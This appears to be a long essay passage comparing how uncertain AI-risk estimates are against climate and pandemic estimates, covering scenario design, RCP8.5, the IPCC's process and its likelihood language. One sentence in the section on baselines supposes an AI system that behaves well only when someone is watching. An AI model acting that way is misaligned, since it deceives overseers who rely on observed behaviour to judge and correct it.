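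The wording of the question can matter even more than who answers it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal discusses a survey of college graduates that ran alongside the tournament. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. When the researchers mentioned some very unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the medians were 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, both more than half a million times lower. Experts with settled views may be harder to sway, but the problem clearly extends beyond questions about AI.

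### Starting from the past

Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a reference class. The tournament's main questions included one about a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, and history does offer a base rate for that. Williams reports that teams most often put it at 0.3 to 0.35% a year, although they disagreed about how many centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls. Over the 78 years to 2100, the lower rate gives

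1 − (1 − 0.003)^78 ≈ 21%,

and the higher one gives 24%. Most forecasters then lowered the figure, mainly because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. The biorisk experts ended at 8.14% and the superforecasters at 3.63%. Judgement therefore cut the historical figure by a factor of about three in one group and six in the other, but at least there was a figure to cut.

Nuclear war has hardly any base rate to adjust. Most teams used zero, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far short of killing 10% of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some used the rule of three. Under that rule, if an event hasn't happened in *n* tries, one can be 95% confident that its chance per try is below 3/*n*. For 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, that limit is 3.9% a year, which compounds to about 95% by 2100, so the record is compatible with almost any forecast.

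Forecasters tried to draw more evidence from history by counting near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and guessing how likely each had been to end in war. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this requires a judgement about every incident, and that some incidents may still be secret. Even if everyone agreed on the chance of war, they would still disagree about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, while others doubted that even a global nuclear war would.

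A later exercise suggests that nuclear forecasts can be incoherent too. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. PR Newswire's *Will humanity achieve a century of nuclear peace?* gives medians of 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. But the superforecasters of 2022 had given a 1.83% chance of nuclear weapons killing a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, by 2050. A disaster eighty times as large can't be nearly twice as likely, and the five extra years don't explain the difference. The earlier group answered in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have raised its figure. Still, the inconsistency resembles the AI researchers' mistake of rating loss of control as more likely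 than all AI catastrophes together.

### Toby Ord's estimates

The tournament didn't ask for the probability of a climate catastrophe, but Toby Ord estimated it in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, along with other risks over the next hundred years. He put AI at 1 in 10, engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that he put climate change and nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 each. These figures are for existential catastrophe, which Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes permanent collapse or dystopia as well as extinction, so his numbers should be somewhat higher than the tournament's.

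Ord's estimates are one person's judgements, informed by research. He warned readers not to treat them as completely objective, and said each could easily be three times too high or too low. Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds even that margin surprisingly narrow, and says it is unclear whether the AI figure covers deliberate misuse of AI.

For AI, Ord started from surveys in which researchers saw about an even chance that machines would outperform people at almost everything within the century. His overall risk of 1 in 10 then implies about a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such machines arrive. The 1 in 5 figure was a judgement about something nobody had observed.

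Ord's climate estimate is better supported. *The Precipice Revisited* divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming the carbon causes and how much damage the warming does. When he wrote *The Precipice*, he read the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity as leaving about a 1 in 6 chance of a value above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from that possibility. The IPCC has since narrowed the range, and emissions have stayed well below the worst of the old scenarios. Ord concludes that both changes have lowered the risk.

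He also discusses what has changed in AI, including the shift from game-playing systems to language models and the race between the largest companies. But no formula connects either change to the 1 in 10 estimate, so a reader who agrees with everything he writes about them still can't tell whether the estimate should now be 5% or 20%.

Other people's estimates differ widely for both AI and pandemics. Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005% for the risk from AI by 2120, a twenty-thousandth of Ord's figure. The estimates Williams collects for biological risks range from 0.01% to Ord's 3.3%, a factor of 330. Differences in definition explain only some of this variation.

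### Ice sheets and economic damage

Ord's good news about climate change concerns carbon and warming. He offers no comparable update on damage, which has to be estimated less from physics and more from expert judgment.

Sea-level models, for example, can predict how much water expands as it warms, but they are still unreliable on how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica could slide into the sea or break up. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Jonathan Bamber and colleagues therefore asked 22 specialists for ranges, and gave more weight to those who did well on test questions with known answers. The combined judgement was that if the world warms by 2°C, ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. At 5°C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm.

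In both cases the 95% value is more than three times the median. For climate sensitivity, the top of the IPCC's very likely range is only 1.7 times its best estimate. Bamber's team also found that experts had become less certain since the IPCC's 2013 report because they had learned about more ways for the ice to move. The IPCC used the study in 2021, but only in projections it labelled "low confidence".

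Putting a price on the damage takes even more guesswork. Economists use a damage function, which converts a temperature into a loss of economic output. A common type, following William Nordhaus's DICE model, assumes that losses grow with roughly the square of warming. In one version, the share of output left after T degrees of warming is

1 / (1 + (T/20.46)²).

In a 2012 paper, the economist Martin Weitzman added another term, (T/6.081)^6.754, inside the outer brackets. He chose it so that the economy would lose half its output at 6°C and 99% at 12°C.

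| Warming | Output lost, original function | Output lost, Weitzman's version |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12°C | 25.6% | 99% |

Economists would have great difficulty telling the two functions apart using data from 2°C of warming, but at 6°C one predicts a bad recession and the other the ruin of civilisation. Robert Pindyck complained in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) that modellers had made up their damage functions. There is no theoretical reason for losses to grow with the square of temperature, and nobody has lived through 6°C of warming. He thought the models' precision was misleading and that it would be better to ask which catastrophes are plausible and roughly how likely they are, which is much closer to how people estimate the risk from AI.

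### When the tail decides the answer

These guesses matter because extreme outcomes can account for much of the expected loss. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is a 90% chance of 3°C of warming, a 9% chance of 6°C and a 1% chance of 12°C. The original function gives an expected loss of 2.9% of output, about a third of it from the two hotter outcomes. Weitzman's version gives 8.1%, with two-thirds from those outcomes.

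In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman had shown more generally that, under some standard economic assumptions, uncertainty about how fast the probabilities of extreme warming fall is alone enough to make the expected loss infinite, however small the chance of disaster. If each extra degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but does 1.5 times as much harm, it adds three-quarters as much to the expected loss, and the total stays finite. If it does 2.5 times as much harm, it adds 1.25 times as much, and the total grows without limit. Scientists have too few observations of extreme warming to establish how fast the probabilities fall.

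Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under rather special conditions, including a willingness to pay without limit to avoid the worst outcomes. Weitzman accepted that nobody should take the infinity literally, and suggested capping the loss at a value placed on civilisation's survival. But the answer then depends heavily on the cap, which is another judgement. His argument shows that a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy can depend on its least certain numbers, just as a decision about AI can depend on whether the probability of extinction is 3% or 0.38%. It doesn't show that climate catastrophe is likely.

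### How far the measured part reaches

Climate and pandemic estimates still seem to be constrained by physical and historical evidence in a way that AI estimates are not. Somebody who fears 12°C of warming has to say where the carbon would come from. Even if each doubling of carbon dioxide caused 5°C of warming, reaching 12°C would take 2.4 doublings from the pre-industrial 280 parts per million, to about 1,480 parts per million, more than three times today's level. Somebody who expects natural pandemics to kill 1% of humanity every decade has to explain why they haven't been doing so. AI forecasters have no similar calculation that would rule out a 50% chance of catastrophe, or a 0.0005% chance.

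But plentiful data on small disasters can be of very little use for estimating the risk of the largest ones. titotal describes researchers who collected more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the size of an attack and its frequency. Extending this trend to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause human extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight bend in the trend line could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

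Records of past plagues are more useful for estimating the risk of natural pandemics than of engineered ones, because they provide little evidence about a pathogen designed to be worse than any before it. AI may now make such a pathogen easier to design. In a study of AI-enabled biorisk by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities. Uncertainty about AI therefore adds to the uncertainty in estimates for engineered pandemics.

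The fair comparison for an AI risk probability is an estimate of climate or pandemic catastrophe, such as Ord's 1 in 1,000 or the biorisk experts' 1%. Comparing it with climate sensitivity or an infection fatality rate makes AI forecasting look uniquely subjective, but much of the contrast comes from asking about catastrophe. The tournament's 3% for AI and 1% for engineered pathogens both rest on judgement, so anyone who rejects the first for that reason should also reject the second.

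The remaining difference affects how governments can justify policies. A government can justify cutting emissions by the damage it expects from 2.9°C of warming, and preparing for pandemics by the harm the last one caused, without settling the chance of human extinction. Some AI policies also have ordinary justifications, such as preventing cyberattacks. But a proposal to halt the development of more capable AI usually relies on the risk of catastrophe, so its supporters have to defend an estimate of that risk, which is the hardest figure to defend in any of the three fields.

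## What conditions are attached to the figures?

The projection that the world will warm by 2.9°C assumes that climate policies stay as they were in 2025. The same researchers have projected warming under six other sets of assumptions, so a minister can look up what stronger policies would change. Readers can't make a similar comparison for the forecast that AI has a 3% chance of causing human extinction, because the forecasters never agreed on an assumption about policy. Critics often attribute this to a lack of agreed scenarios for AI. Researchers have published several sets of scenarios since 2022, but none has become a common standard, and some of the obstacles to one will be hard to remove.

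### One set of assumptions for many models

Projecting the climate of 2100 takes several groups of researchers. Some use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use, to turn a description of a possible future into yearly emissions. Climate modellers feed those emissions into their own models, and others use the resulting temperatures and rainfall to estimate the effects on harvests or coastlines. The climate teams agree in advance on which scenarios to run. If each team chose its own emissions, nobody could tell whether two projections differed because of the emissions or the way the models represent the physics. A full climate model also takes so much computing power that a team can run only a few scenarios.

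The 2011 set contained four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs), numbered from 2.6 to 8.5. The numbers are levels of forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre, rather than temperatures, so RCP8.5 has a little over twice the forcing of doubled carbon dioxide. In 2017 researchers replaced the RCPs with the "shared socioeconomic pathways" (SSPs), five stories about population, economic growth and technology that they paired with levels of forcing. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines rapid growth powered by fossil fuels with the highest RCP forcing level. The 2026 scenarios have names such as "High" and "Medium".

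Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* how they designed the latest set of scenarios. They began with a meeting in Reading in 2023, then sent drafts to about 80 advisers and later to the public. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) report in *Factcheck* that the IPCC also commented, but that its comments counted no more than anyone else's.

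All seven scenarios assume that climate change does no damage to the economy that produces the emissions, a condition that hardly anyone quotes. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave the damage out so that other researchers can estimate it from the climate results, and they acknowledge that this matters most in the hottest scenarios. In the High scenario, 3.3°C of warming has no effect on the economy.

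### Degrees per thousand billion tonnes

Governments control emissions more directly than temperature, so they need a way to convert between the two. The conversion is simple because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but the land and oceans also absorb a smaller share of each extra tonne emitted, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

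Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions* gives the IPCC's best estimate as 0.45°C of warming per thousand billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. The IPCC also states this range as 1.0 to 2.3°C per thousand billion tonnes of carbon. These numbers are larger only because a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Suppose governments are choosing between keeping the climate policies of 2025 and rolling them back. Those choices correspond roughly to Medium and High, and in Hausfather's totals the two scenarios emit 2,814 and 3,820 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100. The rollback adds 1,006 billion tonnes, so

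extra warming ≈ 0.45 × 1.006 ≈ 0.45°C,

with a likely range of about 0.27 to 0.63°C. Hausfather's climate model gave 2.9°C and 3.3°C, a difference of 0.4°C.

The rule is less accurate over larger gaps. High and SSP5-8.5 differ by about 3,780 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is 1.7°C by the rule but 1.4°C in the model. The rule also leaves out methane and other gases, and the IPCC finds limited evidence for applying it once people remove more carbon dioxide than they emit. Within those limits, a tonne has about the same effect whoever emits it, so a government can estimate the warming from a single power station. A plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year for 40 years adds about 0.00007°C.

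### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 began as a deliberately extreme case. When modellers published it in 2011, world emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by almost 50%, and clean energy was still expensive in most countries. McSweeney and colleagues report that the scenario stood at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. It therefore assumed that governments did nothing about the climate and that almost everything else pushed emissions up.

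Many researchers then called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which sounds like a description of where the world is heading. The phrase conveys the scenario's assumption about governments but leaves out its other assumptions. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. Climate scientists also kept running RCP8.5 because the effects of that much warming stand out clearly from natural variation.

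Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely one. Coal use had levelled off, whereas RCP8.5, the worst-case scenario, assumes it will grow fivefold by 2100. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) replied the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, pointing out that an opinion piece in the *Wall Street Journal* had already used an earlier version of the argument to dismiss the need for rapid emissions cuts.

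Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* because its total emissions were within 1% of the historical total. This is weak support because the scenarios differ little in their early years and most of RCP8.5's extra coal comes later. By the same method, two milder scenarios from the 2017 set matched near-term emissions better than SSP5-8.5 did.

The 2026 set of climate scenarios has no equivalent of SSP5-8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues call emissions at that level implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent trends, and their High scenario emits about half as much. They also dropped scenarios without climate policy. The new scenarios start from current policies, which then stay the same, weaken or strengthen. No scenario now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout the century.

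A conditional projection isn't wrong just because its condition never came about. In May 2026 Donald Trump declared on social media that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", but the IPCC didn't make the scenario in question, RCP8.5. Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, adds that modellers have drawn up new scenarios for every round since the 1990s. The White House had a stronger case a year earlier, when it complained in an executive order that federal agencies had used RCP8.5 misleadingly, and cited scientists' own warnings against presenting it as a likely outcome.

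Progress on emissions also probably explains only part of the change. Chris Smith, who helped design the new scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that the world had made RCP8.5 implausible by bending the curve of emissions. But Hausfather and colleagues estimate that progress accounts for only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C difference between RCP8.5 and the new Medium scenario, because the average scenario without climate policy led to only about 3.5°C of warming. Even the 0.7°C is uncertain, since nobody can observe a world in which governments did nothing. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new top scenario, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*.

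### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider foresaw this sort of misreading in 2001, when he argued that readers would make up their own probabilities if scenario builders gave none. Two scenario builders, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, replied that human choices don't have probabilities the way physical processes do.

Scenario builders still mostly take the second view. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that probabilities for emissions require subjective judgements that researchers don't widely share, and they leave the question to others. But they can't avoid likelihood entirely, because they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, published by AEI, a conservative American think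 tank, objects that nobody formally assesses whether the highest scenario is plausible. The upper limit fell by about a fifth during the design, according to Pielke, a political scientist and long-standing critic of RCP8.5, who puts the High scenario's emissions at 4,349 billion tonnes in the draft and 3,438 billion in the final version.

Investors, among others, want probabilities because an asset's value is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely they are. In *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025) estimate these probabilities in two ways. One method starts from the carbon prices that economists recommend and corrects for how far governments have fallen short of them. The other assumes that the world won't spend more on cutting emissions than it spends on health care, takes account of today's carbon prices, and otherwise spreads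 the probability as evenly as possible. The two methods give similar results, with median warming of around 2.75°C in 2100 and a 35–40% chance of more than 3°C.

These figures are forecasts, and they depend on political judgements that the scenario builders wanted to avoid. But the history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider. Researchers gave it no probability, and readers assumed it was the most likely scenario. Calling it "unlikely" from the start might have prevented much of the confusion without requiring agreement on a percentage.

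### Four scenarios at a time

Epidemiologists took up shared scenarios much later. In December 2020, American researchers set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub so that many teams could project the epidemic under the same assumptions. For each round, the Hub's coordinators usually pick two important unknowns and give each two values, which makes four scenarios. Every team runs all four through its own model and reports a distribution for cases, hospital admissions and deaths over the following months. The Hub then combines the distributions.

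In a round that Rebekah Borchering and colleagues described in May 2021, six teams projected the US epidemic up to September. The unknowns were how many people would get vaccinated and how far they would keep up precautions such as wearing masks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if people stay careful, the teams project 20,000 deaths with high vaccination and 50,000 with low vaccination. If people don't stay careful, the projections are 40,000 and 120,000. High vaccination then saves 30,000 lives if people are careful and 80,000 if they aren't, so a health official can see that a vaccination campaign is worthwhile without having to guess how people will behave.

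The conditions attached to epidemic projections go out of date quickly. Emily Howerton and colleagues (2023) found that the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub's scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks before an unforeseen variant invalidated their assumptions. However, the Hub can start another round within weeks, while climate modellers replace their scenarios every six to eight years.

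### The Omicron scenarios

Scenarios can also mislead because of who chooses them and why. In December 2021, modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine projected that the Omicron variant would kill about 25,000 to 75,000 people in England by the end of April if the government added no further restrictions. Their four scenarios differed in how well Omicron escaped existing immunity and how well boosters worked, but all assumed that it was as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing.

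Fraser Nelson, then the editor of *The Spectator*, asked on Twitter why the modellers hadn't included a scenario with a milder virus. Graham Medley, who chaired the group of modellers advising the government, answered that it wouldn't inform anything, because decision-makers were interested in situations that required a decision. "We generally model what we are asked to model," he wrote. Nelson suspected that the modellers were leaving out any outcome that wouldn't require restrictions.

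Medley had a point, since a government needs to prepare for the worst, and in early December nobody knew how severe Omicron was. But the chance of a mild virus was also relevant to the decision, because it was a reason to wait. Deaths in this kind of model rise in proportion to severity. On 31 December, the UK Health Security Agency estimated that Omicron's risk of hospital admission was about a third of Delta's. If the risk of death fell by as much, the projected range would become roughly 8,000 to 25,000 deaths. The original range of 25,000 to 75,000 applied only if the variant was severe, but people had read it as covering everything that might happen.

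### Does AI lack agreed scenarios?

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel now gives its members scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% under the slow scenario and 10% under the rapid one. The medians were 1% and 5% for a catastrophe by 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for one by 2030.

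Readers can combine these figures with their own views about progress. Leaving aside the panel's moderate scenario, someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance gets an overall risk by 2100 of

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%,

while someone who gives it a 10% chance gets 2.8%.

The gap between 2% and 10% reflects more than the speed of progress. If progress is very rapid by 2030, governments have probably chosen not to restrain it, so forecasters may have counted weak regulation as part of the danger. The short descriptions don't mention regulation, and some panellists assumed that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

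*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI by 2030. Panelists judge which scenario best matches the general level of progress, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario describes would still count as slow. The slow category therefore covers everything from stagnation to near-AGI, which makes a 2% risk under it hard to interpret.

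The Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, varied policy instead of progress. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With these efforts, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 fell from 21.5% to about 12% for dangerous AI capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers. The number of risks with a probability above 10% fell from 18 to five, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

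This is the closest AI forecasting has come to climate science's comparisons of current and stronger policies, but the researchers didn't specify the AI policies. They kept the description short because they feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor the experts on a number with no clear meaning. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies as a result. If one expert pictured compulsory licences and another a voluntary code, the drop from 21.5% to 12% doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy a government could enact.

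In 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four trajectories for AI up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The AI Futures Project expects that AI researchers could replace human ones in 2027, provided only that nobody deliberately slows development. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute on the possibility that AI research will accelerate until progress that would now take much longer fits into months.

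| Scenarios | What varies | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AI's abilities in 2030 | Regulation and companies' safety practices |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Effort to reduce the risks | Which policies, and how fast AI improves |
| OECD | The pace of progress to 2030 | How dangerous each outcome would be |
| AI Futures Project | Nothing, as there is one condition | What a deliberate slowdown would change |

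AI forecasters do have scenarios, most of which specify how fast AI improves up to about 2030, but they haven't agreed on which ones to use. The panel's rapid scenario sounds like the OECD's accelerating one, but the two organisations wrote them separately, and a world that fits one might not fit the other. Climate modellers had a strong reason to agree on scenarios, because many teams needed emissions figures for their models in time for the next IPCC report. Most AI forecasters have no model that requires such inputs. They could still gain from a common set, because if two panels disagreed under the same detailed scenario, they would know that the disagreement didn't come just from assuming different policies.

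### No clean baseline

A baseline without added policy is fairly easy to describe in climate science. A coal company's emissions do it almost no harm, so without climate policy it has little reason to cut them for the climate's sake.

AI companies have a reason to make their systems controllable even if no government asks them to, because customers pay for systems that do what they want. For instance, rewarding a chatbot for answers that people prefer makes it better at following instructions and can teach it to refuse dangerous requests. A baseline without any safety work is unrealistic because it would have companies selling products that ignored their users.

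Forecasters have to decide how much safety work counts as normal product development, and there is no natural place to draw the line. Companies won't necessarily do enough of this work on their own, because a system that behaved well only when someone was watching would sell just as well as one that always did.

Past policy has shaped the climate baseline too, which makes the contrast with climate smaller. Hausfather and colleagues describe how German and Japanese subsidies, and later Chinese investment, made solar panels cheap. A modeller who assumes no future climate policy but keeps the cheap panels is still including an effect of past policy. The 2026 scenarios avoid this problem by using the policies of 2025 as their reference point instead of a world without climate policy.

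AI forecasters could do the same by listing the laws and company practices in force on a given date and assuming that they continue. The list would be harder to write, since much of what companies do about safety is internal, and it would go out of date quickly. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed on 10 June 2026, and two days later the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. Forecasters would also have to decide whether to assume that safety techniques keep improving. If the baseline holds them fixed while AI becomes far more capable, it will exaggerate the danger.

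### Could training compute play the part of carbon dioxide?

Even with an agreed baseline, forecasters would need a quantity that governments can control and that predicts the harm, as emissions predict warming. The best candidate is training compute, the number of calculations that a developer uses to train a model. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, and governments can restrict chip sales. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is already presumed to pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

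Forecasters have tried using compute to link policy to outcomes. In a workshop that Will Aldred reported on for the forecasting site Metaculus, a developer counted as at the forefront if its training compute was within a factor of ten of that used for the first transformative AI. The forecast probability of more than ten such developers in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on hardware policies. These forecasts connect policy to the number of developers, but someone still has to judge how that number affects the risk.

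Compute also doesn't keep its meaning over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take

10²⁶ / 2^(36/8) ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁴

operations in three years, which is below the EU's threshold. A tonne of carbon dioxide doesn't become more than 20 times as potent in three years. More capable models don't always need more compute either. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less of it to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, which came out about six months earlier.

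The link from ability to catastrophe is weaker still. The same model can help a defender find a security hole or help an attacker exploit it, and the damage depends on who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Scientists could estimate 0.45°C of warming per thousand billion tonnes of CO2 partly because they had more than a century of emissions and temperatures to compare. There is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with compute, so any figure for the extra risk per unit of compute would come from the same judgement as a p(doom). A link of this kind is more realistic for smaller harms such as hacking, which researchers have begun to model.

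### Forecasts that change the outcome

Publishing a forecast can change whether it comes true. Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, showed in 1954 that forecasters can in principle allow for this. If people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, at least one possible forecast will still be right after they react to it.

A forecast of AGI looks more accurate than it deserves if people react by speeding up development, and less accurate if they react by restricting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early dates attract investment, so that AGI takes five years plus half the number of years forecast. A forecast of ten years is then correct, while a forecast of six leads to AGI in eight, an error of two years. Now suppose early dates prompt restrictions, so that AGI takes 15 years minus half the number forecast. A forecast of ten years is again correct, but a forecast of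 six delays AGI to 12 years, an error of six.

Alarming climate projections mainly encourage governments to cut emissions. This reaction takes decades, and modellers can include the new policies in their next set of scenarios.

People react to an epidemic within days. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021) used mobile-phone data to track visits to American businesses in spring 2020. Visits fell by 60%, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of the fall. People mostly stayed away by choice, and were strongly influenced by the number of deaths reported in their county. Epidemiologists therefore have good reason to state what behaviour they assumed.

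For AI, it isn't clear how people will react to a forecast, because the same early date can persuade some to slow development and others to speed it up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund based on similar expectations. *AI 2027* has two endings, a disastrous race and a slowdown. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read it, but when an interviewer asked about a pause, he worried that China wouldn't pause too.

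A trend can also become a target. From the 1990s, chipmakers planned their research around shared roadmaps in which transistor counts kept doubling, and a company that missed a doubling could expect to fall behind. If AI companies and their investors plan around METR's doubling time in the same way, their belief in the trend may make it last longer.

The AI Futures Project's dates assume no deliberate slowdown, so such a slowdown wouldn't prove them wrong. But the assumption doesn't exclude any extra investment that the dates attract, which could bring automated researchers sooner than forecast.

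## Is there an AI equivalent of the IPCC?

People who call for an "IPCC for AI" usually want a body that governments will trust to say which figures the evidence supports. The International AI Safety Report and a scientific panel at the United Nations now partly fit this description. Neither has published a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI, so the numbers in public debate still come from surveys, individual forecasters and companies.

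### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its members are governments, which decide what each report will cover and approve its summary.

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline for governments to amend and approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected officers choose among them. The authors, who are volunteers, write a first draft for other experts to review and a second for experts and governments, and must respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and responded to 78,007 comments, or about 333 per author.

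Government delegates then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, and a sentence stays in only if all of them accept it. The authors attend and can reject wording that the full report doesn't support, but they can't make delegates accept a sentence just because it is true. In 2014, delegates removed graphs showing emissions for countries grouped by income from the summary on cutting emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led one of the chapters, suggested calling the result a summary *by* policymakers. The removed material stayed in the full report, which far fewer officials read.

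This influence makes it harder for governments to dispute the findings later. In 2021 every delegation, including those of the big oil exporters, accepted as unequivocal that humans had warmed the planet.

A full IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a 2026 article by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations. The seventh cycle began in 2023 and has gone slowly. Governments approved the outlines of the three main reports in early 2025, but at a meeting that October they couldn't agree when to publish them. Many wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, but others, including India and Saudi Arabia, thought that timetable was too rushed. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

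### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. The likelihood scale gives words such as "very likely" a fixed numerical meaning. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high", depending on how much evidence there is and how consistent it is. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin they have tossed a thousand times and to a bent coin they have never tossed, but they would have much more confidence in the first estimate.

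AI risk probabilities usually come without a confidence rating. A 3% chance of extinction is a likelihood, and on the IPCC's confidence scale it would probably rate "very low confidence". Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should give a likelihood only when the evidence is good enough, so authors who followed it might well decline to put any number on extinction from AI.

Translating AI figures into the IPCC's words shows another problem:

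| IPCC term | Probability | AI figure in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 70%: superforecasters, AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 62%: experts, same event |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 18.3%: mean answer of AI researchers on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 3%: AI experts in the 2022 tournament, extinction by 2100 |
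| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 0.38%: superforecasters in the tournament, extinction by 2100 |

The IPCC's likelihood scale puts 62% and 70% in different categories, though the difference hardly matters, but it has only one term for everything below 1%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the lowest published estimate of 0.0005% would both count as "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 760 times the second. This lack of detail matters little for most climate findings, but for human extinction it could decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

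Readers also misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probabilities they thought the IPCC meant. People's answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be and "very unlikely" as more likely. The answers also varied widely between people, partly in line with their politics and views on climate change.

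Letting people consult the IPCC's table of definitions helped little. They did better when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In 2014, Budescu's team reported repeating the experiment with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words again helped. The IPCC still mostly puts the definitions in a footnote.

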